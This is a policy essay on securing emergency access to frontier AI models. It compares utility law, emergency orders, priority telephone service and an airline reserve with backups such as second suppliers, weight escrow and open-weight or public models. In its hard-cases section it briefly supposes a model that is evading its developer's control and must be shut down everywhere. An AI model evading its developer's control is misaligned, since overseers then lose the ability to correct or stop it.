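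Public utilities owe their customers more. A state commission typically gives a power company its own territory and sets prices that cover its reasonable costs plus a profit. In return, the company must connect every household there, build enough capacity for the demand it expects, and get permission before it abandons a service. Customers pay for spare generators through their bills. Even so, a utility does not guarantee uninterrupted power, and its terms commonly limit its liability for outages unless it was grossly negligent.

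Section 201 of the Communications Act of 1934 requires a telephone carrier to supply service on reasonable request. Section 202 forbids unreasonable discrimination between customers. Section 214 forbids a carrier from ending service to a community without permission from the Federal Communications Commission. A hospital that depends on a hosted model would mainly want the equivalent of sections 201 and 214.

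In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that utility law is well suited to AI because a few companies control the chips, the cloud and the models. They want rules set in advance because antitrust suits take years and deal with one abuse at a time. They also warn that the failure of a single supplier could damage critical infrastructure. They respond to the objection that AI changes too quickly to regulate by arguing that the industry's basic structure is fairly stable.

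That reply is more convincing for chips and cloud computing than for models. OpenAI's share of business spending on models fell by almost half in two years. A power company can spend decades recovering the cost of a plant from customers who can't leave, but a developer has no protected territory. If only one developer had to keep spare machines, it would have to charge more than its competitors or accept lower profits. The old law also requires a carrier to accept everyone, so it gives little guidance to a developer that is short of chips and has to decide whom to serve first.

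### Three arrangements for emergencies

Section 202(c) of the US Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary require companies to generate or deliver electricity during a war, a shortage or another emergency. If the companies involved can't agree on payment, federal regulators set it. In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the Energy Department ordered its owner, Consumers Energy, to keep it available for 90 days. The department later renewed the order more than once. Consumers Energy put the net cost of the first five weeks at $29 million. Michigan's attorney general argued that there was no emergency.

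The closest parallel for AI is retiring a model. An official with a similar power could make a developer keep an old model running for another 90 days, and the developer would need little preparation because the model already works. The Campbell case also shows that a temporary order can easily become a lasting policy.

Congress has already had to settle a conflict between electricity supply and public health. In 2005 the Energy Department ordered a plant near Washington to run after its owner had shut it over air pollution, and the owner later paid a fine for exceeding a pollution limit while obeying the order. Congress changed the law in 2015 so that a company following such an order no longer breaks environmental law. In return, an order that conflicts with environmental law may cover only the hours the emergency requires, must keep the harm as low as practicable, and expires within 90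 days unless the department renews it.

For priority telephone service, by contrast, the cybersecurity agency CISA enrols officials, hospital staff, utility workers and others before an emergency. When the network is congested, an enrolled user dials a code, and the carrier puts the call at the front of the queue for the next free line. The mobile version has five priority levels. National leaders come first, followed by military and disaster commanders, public health and police commanders, utilities and welfare services, and recovery work. Under the FCC's original rules for the mobile version, carriers were also to leave a reasonable amount of capacity for the public. A related programme obliges carriers to repair enrolled organisations' lines before other customers'.

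A developer could copy much of this cheaply by marking the accounts of hospitals and network defenders in advance, so that its software would serve them first if chips ran short. This priority would not help them if the whole service were down.

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet gives the Pentagon extra airlift capacity in a crisis. Since the early 1950s, American airlines have contracted to provide some of their aircraft when needed, in return for preference for the Pentagon's peacetime business of flying troops and cargo. The Pentagon can call up the aircraft in three stages, for a regional crisis, a major war or a national mobilisation. The airlines fly the aircraft with their own crews, keep at least four crews for each committed aircraft and have to be ready within about one to three days. The Pentagon has activated the fleet for the Gulf War, the invasion of Iraq and the 2021 evacuation from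 Afghanistan, when 18 aircraft from six airlines carried evacuees onward from bases outside the country.

| | Power plant orders | Priority telephone service | Civil Reserve Air Fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | An order during the emergency | FCC rules and advance enrolment | A contract the airline chose to sign |
| Preparation | None required | Carriers know the priority users | Airlines commit aircraft and crews |
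| Payment | Agreed or regulated compensation | Government funds and customers' fees | Peacetime business, plus pay for each flight |
| Equivalent for a frontier model | Postponing a retirement | Marked accounts that go first | Reserved chips and engineers on call |

The airline model fits frontier AI best because it secures machines and staff in advance but lets the company use them until an emergency. A developer could promise a fixed share of its chips and run its own research on them until they are needed.

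Preference in awarding a few government contracts would probably not persuade a leading AI developer to promise much capacity. Some charter airlines earn much of their income from military flights, but Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of the company's annualised revenue in August 2026. To offer a large enough reward, the government would have to pay a fee for the reserved capacity itself or combine the purchases of many agencies.

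### The case for a duty, premise by premise

The argument for an emergency duty to serve has four premises:

1. Some work in a national emergency needs a frontier model.
2. The developer can withhold the model.
3. Existing contracts and government powers would not secure it in time.
4. A standing duty would secure it, at an acceptable cost.

If all four are true, the government has a good reason to impose the duty. The premises differ a good deal in strength.

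Sceptics can object to the first premise because the loss of a frontier model has not yet decided the outcome of any well-documented emergency. The programmers in Hua's study barely slowed down without Fable 5, and hospitals' sepsis alarms mostly use narrower systems. The premise is hard to defend for hospitals or agencies in general, but much easier to defend for a team hunting intruders in a power company's network, because the attackers may have a newer model than the team's fallback. The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos also supports this narrower claim. The premise's claim about "some work" is therefore probably true, but it may cover only a few tasks.

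A developer also seems to have little reason to withhold a model from a paying customer in a crisis, because it would lose revenue and damage its reputation, perhaps permanently. During its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic offered to keep serving the department while it changed suppliers. However, Anthropic cut off Windsurf in 2025. Ramzanali and Rajan add a case from January 2026, in which press reports suggested that Anthropic had stopped its competitor xAI from using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. Cursor was Anthropic's customer and xAI was Cursor's, so a company can lose access to a model without having any contract with the developer. It is true that developers have little reason to refuse service, but deliberate refusal is only one cause of a cut-off and perhaps not the most likely one in an emergency. A duty that only forbade refusals would not help if a developer wanted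 to provide service but had no spare machines.

The third premise is the weakest. It is true of the contracts that agencies are known to have signed, but the government could buy better ones, and it can already place a rated order. Defenders of the premise can reply that a rated order may come too late if the developer has not prepared for it, and that a rural hospital can't negotiate much more than a standard contract. These are good reasons to arrange something in advance, but they don't show that a statute is necessary, because the Civil Reserve Air Fleet is itself a set of contracts.

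The cost of the duty depends mostly on whether the reserved machines stand idle. If OpenAI kept 1% of its capacity unused, the reserve would cost about $500 million a year at its planned 2026 spending of $50 billion. If the reserve were needed once every ten years, it would have to prevent $5 billion of harm each time to justify its cost. If the developer instead used the machines for research and interrupted that work in an emergency, the cost might be a tenth as much, and the reserve would have to prevent only $500 million of harm. The one-tenth estimate is a guess, but the airline scheme is affordable for the same reason. Sharing machines this way would not work for classified networks, which need their own.

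Critics can also argue that a duty would change developers' behaviour for the worse. If it applied to every model on sale, a developer might keep its next model in-house, as Anthropic and OpenAI are already considering for other reasons. If it applied to every hospital customer, the developer might stop selling to hospitals. Paying for the reserve would make both responses less likely, and limiting the duty to the largest companies would exempt start-ups. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a safety bill in Congress, already has a suitable threshold. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a "very large" developer as one with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years.

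The four premises therefore support paid commitments for a few named uses better than they support a general duty to supply everyone. Compulsion would be easier to justify if the government offered a fair price and every capable developer refused.

### Equal treatment is not continuity

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a different rule, which they call AI neutrality. They want Congress to forbid developers from discriminating unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers, meaning those whose circumstances are alike in the ways that matter. The rule would cover access, price, speed and quality of service. It would also cover a developer's own products and companies it has invested in.

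Ramzanali and Rajan's main concern is a conflict of interest. Anthropic sold Claude to Windsurf but also sold its own coding tool, Claude Code, so weakening Windsurf could have helped Anthropic. OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, so OpenAI has a reason to favour Harvey over other legal start-ups that use its models. They also cite a Federal Trade Commission investigation, which found that a large cloud company had given a start-up's chip orders lower priority to serve a big developer it had partnered with.

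The proposal's sample statute would ban fees for switching to another model or using several at once, and would forbid developers to favour their affiliates when computing capacity is scarce. Developers would have to publish their prices, their reasons for denying service and their policies on who gets priority. They could still offer different service levels at different prices if these were not unjust. The statute makes exceptions for foreign adversaries, sanctions, compliance with other laws and protection against fraud or security threats.

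Ramzanali and Rajan say the rule would have prevented Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. It might have, but "similarly situated" is open to interpretation. Anthropic could have argued that a company about to be bought by its main competitor was in a different position from an ordinary customer, especially when chips were scarce. A court would have had to decide whether that difference was legitimate, and Windsurf had less than five days' notice of the cutoff.

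The sample statute forbids unreasonable differences in uptime between customers, but it sets no minimum uptime. A neutral developer could therefore leave a hospital without a model by shutting the model down for everyone. In the June 2026 suspension, every Fable 5 customer lost access at once, and the exception for compliance with other laws would have applied anyway.

Neutrality may hurt hospitals in a shortage. Suppose customers need 100 units of computing, of which hospitals need 10, and a fire leaves the developer with 40. The hospitals would get 4 units if the developer cut every customer by the same proportion, but all 10 if it served them first and left the other 30 for everyone else. The sample statute bans only an "undue or unreasonable preference", and a judge would probably find it reasonable to put emergency care before advertising. But a developer afraid of lawsuits might choose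 proportional cuts unless the statute expressly allowed emergency priority.

The gap exists partly because Ramzanali and Rajan modelled their general rule on section 202 of the Communications Act, which covers discrimination. An emergency duty would also need to draw on sections 201 and 214. Neutrality would still help emergency planners. A hospital that could read a developer's priority policy would know whether to expect service in a shortage, and a ban on switching fees would make a second supplier cheaper.

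### Bills that would stop a model

A duty to keep a model running can conflict with the need to stop it. Developers' safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, deal mainly with the danger of letting people use a model. So do the bills in Congress.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding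 federal safety standards.

Hashim and colleagues do not describe a duty to supply a model in any of the three. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors do not mention one either. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. The commerce secretary would get that authority almost at once, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start.

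Under the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", which might affect people who rely on it. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve help with a weapon, a serious crime committed without human oversight, or a loss of control over the model. Trahan has since revised the bill, so these details may have changed.

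The secretary could limit the order to particular users, purposes or channels of access. This is the bill's most useful feature for emergencies, because the secretary could close a model to the public while hospitals kept using it. But the section on emergency orders does not require the secretary to limit an order this way, to estimate how many patients or networks a suspension would harm, or to arrange an older model for them. The bill includes a test of whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but only as the standard for outside assessors.

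Users might also get no warning. An order would take effect when the developer received it, although it would include a timetable for compliance. The secretary would have to notify Congress within three days, but would have to publish only final orders, not the provisional ones that come first. A hospital could therefore learn of a suspension only when its software stopped working. Unless the order stated otherwise, it would cover versions adapted from the model, so a hospital's customised version would probably stop too.

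A provisional order could last up to 45 days. If the developer asked for a hearing on the first day, the secretary would have 30 days to decide, and the order could continue for another week. The 19-day suspension of Fable 5 would have fit within that period. No court could review the provisional order unless the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. A final order would last 90 days and require written findings, and the secretary could renew it only after making new findings.

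The bill would still have improved on what happened in June in one respect, because it would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could not avoid the hearing by sending an export-control letter. But Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave no reasons, so under the bill the parties might have spent the first week arguing over whether the procedure applied.

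None of the nine sections in the official summary of the July text contains a duty to supply. Other proposals also concentrate on stopping models:

- A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).
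- Anthropic's own draft, which Politico published in October, would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported. The reported terms do not include a promise of supply.

The kill switch bill conflicts most directly with an emergency duty. A developer can follow both the bill and the seemingly contradictory ban on disabling models in President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 if it switches a model off only on official orders. Copies on closed military networks are a harder problem, because the developer may be unable to reach them. If the bill applied to these copies, the government would have to decide whether to give the developer a way to shut them down remotely.

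To decide whether to stop a model or keep it running, officials need to estimate how much harm the model might do and how much harm its absence would do. Methods for the first estimate are immature. OpenAI has proposed a federal safety system in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the system's most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The second estimate is no easier to make, and the British government did not ask for one until August 2026.

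The 2015 change to the power plant law suggests how to write the compromise into a statute. Congress could provide that a safety order always overrides a duty to serve and that a developer that obeys the order owes no damages. In exchange, officials would have to exempt emergency users where that was safe, specify what the developer must supply to emergency users who were not exempted, and let the order expire unless they could justify it again.

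### Hard cases

Suppose a developer discovers a dangerous flaw during an epidemic, while thousands of nurses are using its model to summarise charts. The right response depends on the kind of flaw. If a trick lets users obtain instructions for altering the virus, the danger comes mainly from the public. The developer could close public access and keep serving hospitals whose staff it can identify, although someone might steal a nurse's password. If the model has begun to leave allergies out of summaries, the danger is in the hospitals, which should be the first to stop using it. If the model is evading its developer's control, the developer may have to shut it down everywhere, including hospitals.

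An emergency duty therefore needs a safety exception, but a vague one would let a developer cite safety when its real aim was to save money. One solution would be to let the developer suspend the model immediately, provided it gives officials its evidence within a day and supplies an earlier version in the meantime. The developer probably knows the model best, while officials may know more about the threat. According to OpenAI's blueprint, the government has classified intelligence and expertise in biological and other weapons that no company can match.

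Two emergencies can also compete for the same chips. For example, hospitals might need 70 units of computing during an epidemic while defenders of the electricity grid need 60 because of a cyberattack, and the developer has only 100. Proportional cuts would give the hospitals 54 units and the defenders 46. That could be the worst choice, despite looking fair, if the defenders need all 60 to find the intruders before the power goes out. The hospitals, which also need the electricity, could perhaps manage with 40 for a day by postponing billing and insurance letters.

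The priority levels for mobile calls are an imperfect guide to rationing access to models because they rank people mainly by their role. A minister's priority should not put their speechwriter ahead of an intensive care ward. It would be better to rank tasks, with responses to immediate threats to life at the top and paperwork at the bottom. Officials should publish the ranking beforehand and make the final choice themselves, since voters can hold them to account for it. The developer would apply the ranking and report its actual capacity.

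An ally's request is harder to handle, because an American duty would normally protect American users. Britain's defence ministry can ask the Pentagon to give priority to its orders with American companies, but this arrangement covers military supplies and would do little for a British hospital. Congress could let allied hospitals and network defenders enrol in advance and pay for a share of the reserve. In a crisis that hit both countries, American officials would still be under heavy pressure to serve Americans first. Enrolled allies could therefore count on help in a local emergency, such as a British flood, but not in a worldwide attack.

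One argument for including allies in the duty is that it would serve American interests. Attackers who get into a British company's network can use it to reach American customers, and leaving allies out would push those countries further towards Chinese models.

The last case is an emergency use that the developer thinks is wrong. A telephone company has to connect a caller whose opinions it dislikes, and few people hold it responsible for the conversation. But a frontier model may write the plan or choose the target itself, so its developer has a stronger claim to refuse, especially if the developer believes the model will make fatal mistakes. If developers could refuse any use they disapproved of, however, the duty would fail whenever the government and a company disagreed, which is the situation that most worries the Pentagon.

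A workable duty would cover only uses that the developer had agreed to before the emergency. A company that sold a model for analysing satellite images would have to keep supplying it for that purpose during a war, even one the company opposed, but would not have to let it select people to kill. The airline scheme has a similar limit, since airlines carry troops and cargo but do not fly combat missions. The Pentagon would then have no guaranteed supplier for some of its most controversial uses, and would have to find a willing company in peacetime or ask Congress for the power to compel an unwilling one.

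## Other ways to secure access

Hospitals, armies and laboratories can also prepare for a cut-off in ways that don't depend on the developer having a legal duty to maintain access. The table compares five such measures. Its entries are judgements and assume that the user has already set up and tested each measure.

| Measure | Cut-offs it covers | Cut-offs it does not cover | Main cost | Time to start |
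|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | One developer's outage, refusal, retirement of a model or insolvency | Failure of a shared cloud, a general shortage, an order that covers both | Testing two models | Seconds to minutes |
| Copy of the weights, run on the holder's machines | The same, plus a general shortage | An order from a government with power over the copy | Chips, staff and security | Hours, or weeks without machines ready |
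| Open-weight model, run on the user's machines | The same, plus most foreign orders | A ban by the user's own government | Chips, staff and weaker performance | Minutes to hours |
| Publicly built model | Refusal, insolvency and most foreign orders | Its own outages, budget cuts and domestic orders | Tens of billions of dollars at the frontier, much less behind it | Years |
| Reserved computing capacity | Shortage, and outages if the machines are elsewhere | Refusal and government orders, unless the user also has weights | A fee for the chips | Minutes to hours |

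### A second supplier

Contracting with a second supplier is the cheapest measure for most users. Developers usually charge for hosted models by the token, so a hospital pays little for a backup contract it rarely uses. Its main expense is testing, which it has to repeat when either model changes.

Suppose two services are each down for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours. If their failures are independent, the share of the year when both are down is:

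0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

The user would have neither service for about 13 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each service's downtime had a shared cause, such as a failure at a cloud company they both use, that cause alone would take both down for 0.05% of the year, or 4.4 hours. Their remaining failures would overlap for about another 11 minutes, bringing the total to about four and a half hours, roughly 20 times as long.

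A third supplier on the same cloud would remove most of the 11 minutes but none of the 4.4 hours. The user would do better to replace the second supplier with one that shares nothing with the first, even if the replacement is much less reliable. If the replacement were down 2% of the time, both services would be down together for only 53 minutes a year.

Slow switching can cause almost as much downtime as outages that hit both suppliers for the same reason. If the first service's 44 hours of downtime a year come as 22 outages of two hours each, and the user takes ten minutes to switch each time, the user loses 3 hours and 40 minutes a year. One remedy is to send a small share of everyday requests to the second supplier, so that staff find out quickly if its service has stopped working.

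The Pentagon chose this measure when it signed up several developers to replace Claude. A second American supplier gives America's allies less protection, because the US government can restrict both, as it did with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* quotes a French government advisory council that called the June suspension "the materialization of the kill switch". But both restrictions covered only the newest models, so an ally with two suppliers could still use either supplier's older models.

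### A copy of the weights

Companies that buy important software sometimes use escrow, in which a third party holds the source code and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. A developer could similarly deposit a model's weights with an escrow company or the government. The contract would have to define what triggers a release. A bankruptcy filing is easy to verify, but the two sides might disagree about whether the developer had refused to supply the model.

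A model with 500 billion weights fits on a one-terabyte portable drive, but running it is harder. One copy needs at least 13 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. If each copy served 200 people at once, which is a guess, a ministry with 20,000 users would need 100 copies, or 1,300 chips.

The holder also needs engineers who know how to run the model. The developer's safety filters and the software that divides the work among the chips are separate from the weights, so the deposit should include them too. The engineers should start the model from the deposited files at least once a year to check that nothing is missing, because a missing file may be impossible to replace once the developer no longer exists.

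A deposited model loses value unless the developer updates it. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former employee of a frontier developer, calls a model that a government obtains by compulsion "a depreciating asset", which other closed models would overtake within a quarter. The best open-weight models are roughly three to four months behind the best closed ones, so a deposit that isn't updated would lose its advantage over open models in about the same time. It would stay useful longer in cyber defence, where open models are further behind. The deposited model would also keep any refusals the developer trained into it, and the holder would have to retrain it to remove them.

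Every extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves. Someone who stole them could run the model without its filters, and nobody could undo the theft. Anthropic would have good reason not to deposit Mythos with an organisation whose security was weaker than its own. The holder could encrypt the weights and divide the key between two organisations, but it would then have to reach both of them in an emergency.

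### Open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight model offers many of the same benefits, and the user doesn't have to negotiate with the developer. Many American companies already use one, often from China. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) investigated the practice for seven months, and their Republican chairs published a report on 20 November.

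The chairs found that companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Alibaba's Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor. The chairs concluded that no American open-weight model offered the same combination of price and performance. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the latest independent ranking the chairs reviewed.

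Airbnb runs adapted versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how much companies rely on these models.

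DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately. The number of models a company uses is therefore a poor guide to how much it depends on them.

The chairs compare these models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company. The comparison is reasonable when a product's use of such a model is hidden. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.

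The comparison is less convincing for cut-offs, because downloaded copies keep working. Access to newer versions is less certain. The chairs report that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A saved Chinese model is therefore a dependable fallback today but might be outdated in two years.

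The chairs raise two security concerns. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics, which is a good reason to test such a model before giving it important work. The chairs also cite an assessment that the newest model from Zhipu (Z.ai) can build complete cyberattacks, and that someone could remove most of its safeguards for about $4,400. But attackers can download that model whether or not American hospitals use it, so a ban on American use would do little to reduce this danger.

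The chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and high-risk infrastructure, with narrow exceptions. They also want an American open-weight programme and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. If Congress imposed the ban before good American open-weight models existed, a power company might lose its best fallback with nothing similar to replace it.

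Other proposals aim to increase the supply of American open models. In September, a bill to promote them advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour that would protect developers that publish weights from certain liability if they meet set conditions. The Chinese military has sought models from four Chinese developers for a network with no internet connection. It apparently considers open weights good enough for some closed military systems.

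How good a fallback has to be depends on the task. Mozilla fitted trends to measurements of the longest tasks models can complete, based on how long those tasks would take a person. In its September figures, both open and closed models could do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, but closed models were about four months ahead on tasks of eight to twelve hours. Most hospital notes take far less than eight hours to write, but a long search for intruders in a network may not.

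### The case for a public model

A government could also build its own model. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper by Sitaraman and Pascal, proposes that the US government own and run data centres, train models on them and hire the staff to do it. Private developers would continue to operate, under rules like those for public utilities.

Their main argument for a public model is independence. A government with only a few suppliers may have to accept their prices and conditions, and a supplier might withhold its service over a political disagreement. Their example is Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite network, which Ukraine relied on in its war with Russia. In their view, one person should not be able to undermine US policy in a major conflict. They add that a public model would put pressure on private companies even if only agencies could use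 it, because officials could do the work themselves when commercial offers were poor.

Sitaraman and Pascal answer three objections: that a public model would cost too much, that the government could not hire or build fast enough, and that it would duplicate what companies already have. They reply that the model would focus on public needs that companies neglect, and that the government has managed urgent technical projects before, including the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and Operation Warp Speed, which sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines. They see the need to hire many technical staff as a benefit, because they think the government has relied on contractors for too long.

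The reply on duplication is good, because a backup is meant to duplicate something. The historical examples are weaker, because they support generous public funding at least as well as they support a government laboratory. In Operation Warp Speed, the government paid private companies to develop and make vaccines, and contractors built most of the Apollo spacecraft.

Sitaraman and Pascal do not estimate the cost either. They mention a $455 million budget request for an Energy Department AI programme and doubt that it would be enough. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, that sum would last about four days. A public model running on Amazon's machines would also stop working if those machines did. Sitaraman and Pascal complain that existing public programmes rely on private computing, which weakens the independence the programmes are meant to provide.

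Cost is therefore a strong objection to a public frontier model but a much weaker one to a public fallback. The Swiss public model cost far less than a frontier one, and a government could also adapt open weights. Officials could take longer to build a fallback, too, as long as they finish it before the emergency. The staff might be the most valuable part, because the same engineers could test a second supplier or run a deposited copy.

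A public laboratory has its own risks. Legislators could cut its budget, and the officials who could order it to continue could also order it to stop.

### What Britain's money buys

Britain has chosen to invest in companies rather than build a national frontier model. The UK Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million and typically invests £1 million to £10 million in a start-up. In *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), the fund says it will not try to outspend larger economies and will concentrate on areas where Britain could win.

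The £500m fund is small by the standards of frontier development. At about $1.30 to the pound, it would pay for roughly six days of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure. Start-ups can also get up to a million chip-hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That is generous for a start-up, equal to about eight days' use of the entire machine, but a training run on 50,000 chips for 60 days would take 72 million chip-hours.

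The fund's investments could make Britain more independent in parts of the industry. In November it invested in Fractile, a Bristol and London company that is developing AI chips, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). In June, four days before the American order against Fable 5, the government had also promised £1.1 billion for the chip industry (Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026)). If British chip companies succeed, Britain may have more influence over suppliers and better chips for its own data centres. But owning shares in a chip designer does not give a British hospital a replacement when an American model becomes unavailable.

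British technology executives want a much larger programme, with £20 billion of investment. *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on their open letter, in which they warn that the country risks losing resilience and influence. The signatories may include people whose companies would benefit. £20 billion would cover about eight months of spending at Anthropic's recent rate, so it could start a frontier programme but not sustain one. It could pay for a very good fallback if it were spent on data centres, open-weight models and staff.

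### Reserved capacity

A user can reserve computing capacity with the developer or with a cloud company. A reservation with the developer guarantees capacity when demand is high, but it doesn't help if the developer refuses service or a government forbids it. A user who reserves capacity with a cloud company and saves a copy of an open-weight model is also covered in those cases, unless the government's order extends to the cloud company.

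Suppose a group of hospitals wants ten copies of the 500-billion-weight model ready at all times. This would take 130 chips, which would cost about $3.4 million a year at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. The ten copies could serve 2,000 people at once, based on the earlier guess of 200 per copy. The hospitals could pay less if the cloud company rented the chips to others and promised to clear them within an hour of a request. That would be soon enough for notes and summaries, but a team in the middle of a cyberattack might need some chips already running.

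Britain could get a reserve cheaply by using Isambard-AI, which it has already paid for. The machine's roughly 5,400 chips could hold about 400 copies of such a model, enough for some 80,000 people at once on the same guess. The government would need the right to interrupt the start-ups' work, a copy of the model stored on site and staff who had practised the switch. A second site would be better than a larger machine, because one building is still a single point of failure.

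### State ownership of a developer

A government could go further and buy or seize a developer. Ministers could then decide which hospitals to serve first, keep an old model running at a loss and overrule managers who wanted to refuse the army. They would not need a contract that covered every emergency. Sitaraman and Pascal don't propose this, since they want public and private AI to coexist, but some of their arguments support it. They say companies put shareholders first when private and public interests conflict, and that the state has decades of experience guarding dangerous materials.

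The strongest argument against state ownership is that the government might acquire the company but lose the researchers who made it valuable. According to jhallard, a small number of researchers hold most of the knowledge of how to train a leading model. Many are already rich, care about the company's mission and can move to a competitor. A government that replaced the board still couldn't make them stay or work hard. In jhallard's hypothetical scenario, a forced change to a model leads to resignations, delays and nervous investors, and the government eventually has to rescue a company that is no longer at the frontier.

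Events since then only partly fit this account. OpenAI did lose a senior engineer over its Pentagon deal. But jhallard expected a public fight with the government to frighten investors and customers, and Anthropic's share of business spending rose during its dispute. Meta, which jhallard cites as evidence that money cannot buy a place at the frontier, came within a few points of the leaders in April 2026. These cases are an incomplete test because none of the companies came under state control.

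The argument may also weaken with time, as jhallard concedes. If AI takes over more of the research, a developer will depend on fewer people, and a government could control the developer by controlling its executives. Government ownership might therefore be more practical in a few years than it is now.

When jhallard wrote, companies like Anthropic were worth about 25 times their annual revenue. At that multiple, and based on Anthropic's August 2026 revenue, the US government would have to pay about $1.6 trillion to buy the company, or twice the annual US defence budget, although investors may now use a lower multiple. Seizing the company would not avoid this expense, because the US Constitution requires fair compensation.

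Government ownership would also remove a check on the state. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans because it was a separate company with its own lawyers. Managers appointed by a minister would find it much harder to refuse, so the limits would have to come from legislators and courts. Foreign hospitals might trust a model less if the US government owned it.

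A golden share is a cheaper form of control that gives the government a veto over certain decisions without requiring it to own the whole company. The US government took one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company, and can use it to block some plant closures. A similar share in a developer could let the government block a sale to a hostile buyer or the closure of a service that hospitals use. The government would still have to pay for the spare machines, and the researchers could still leave.
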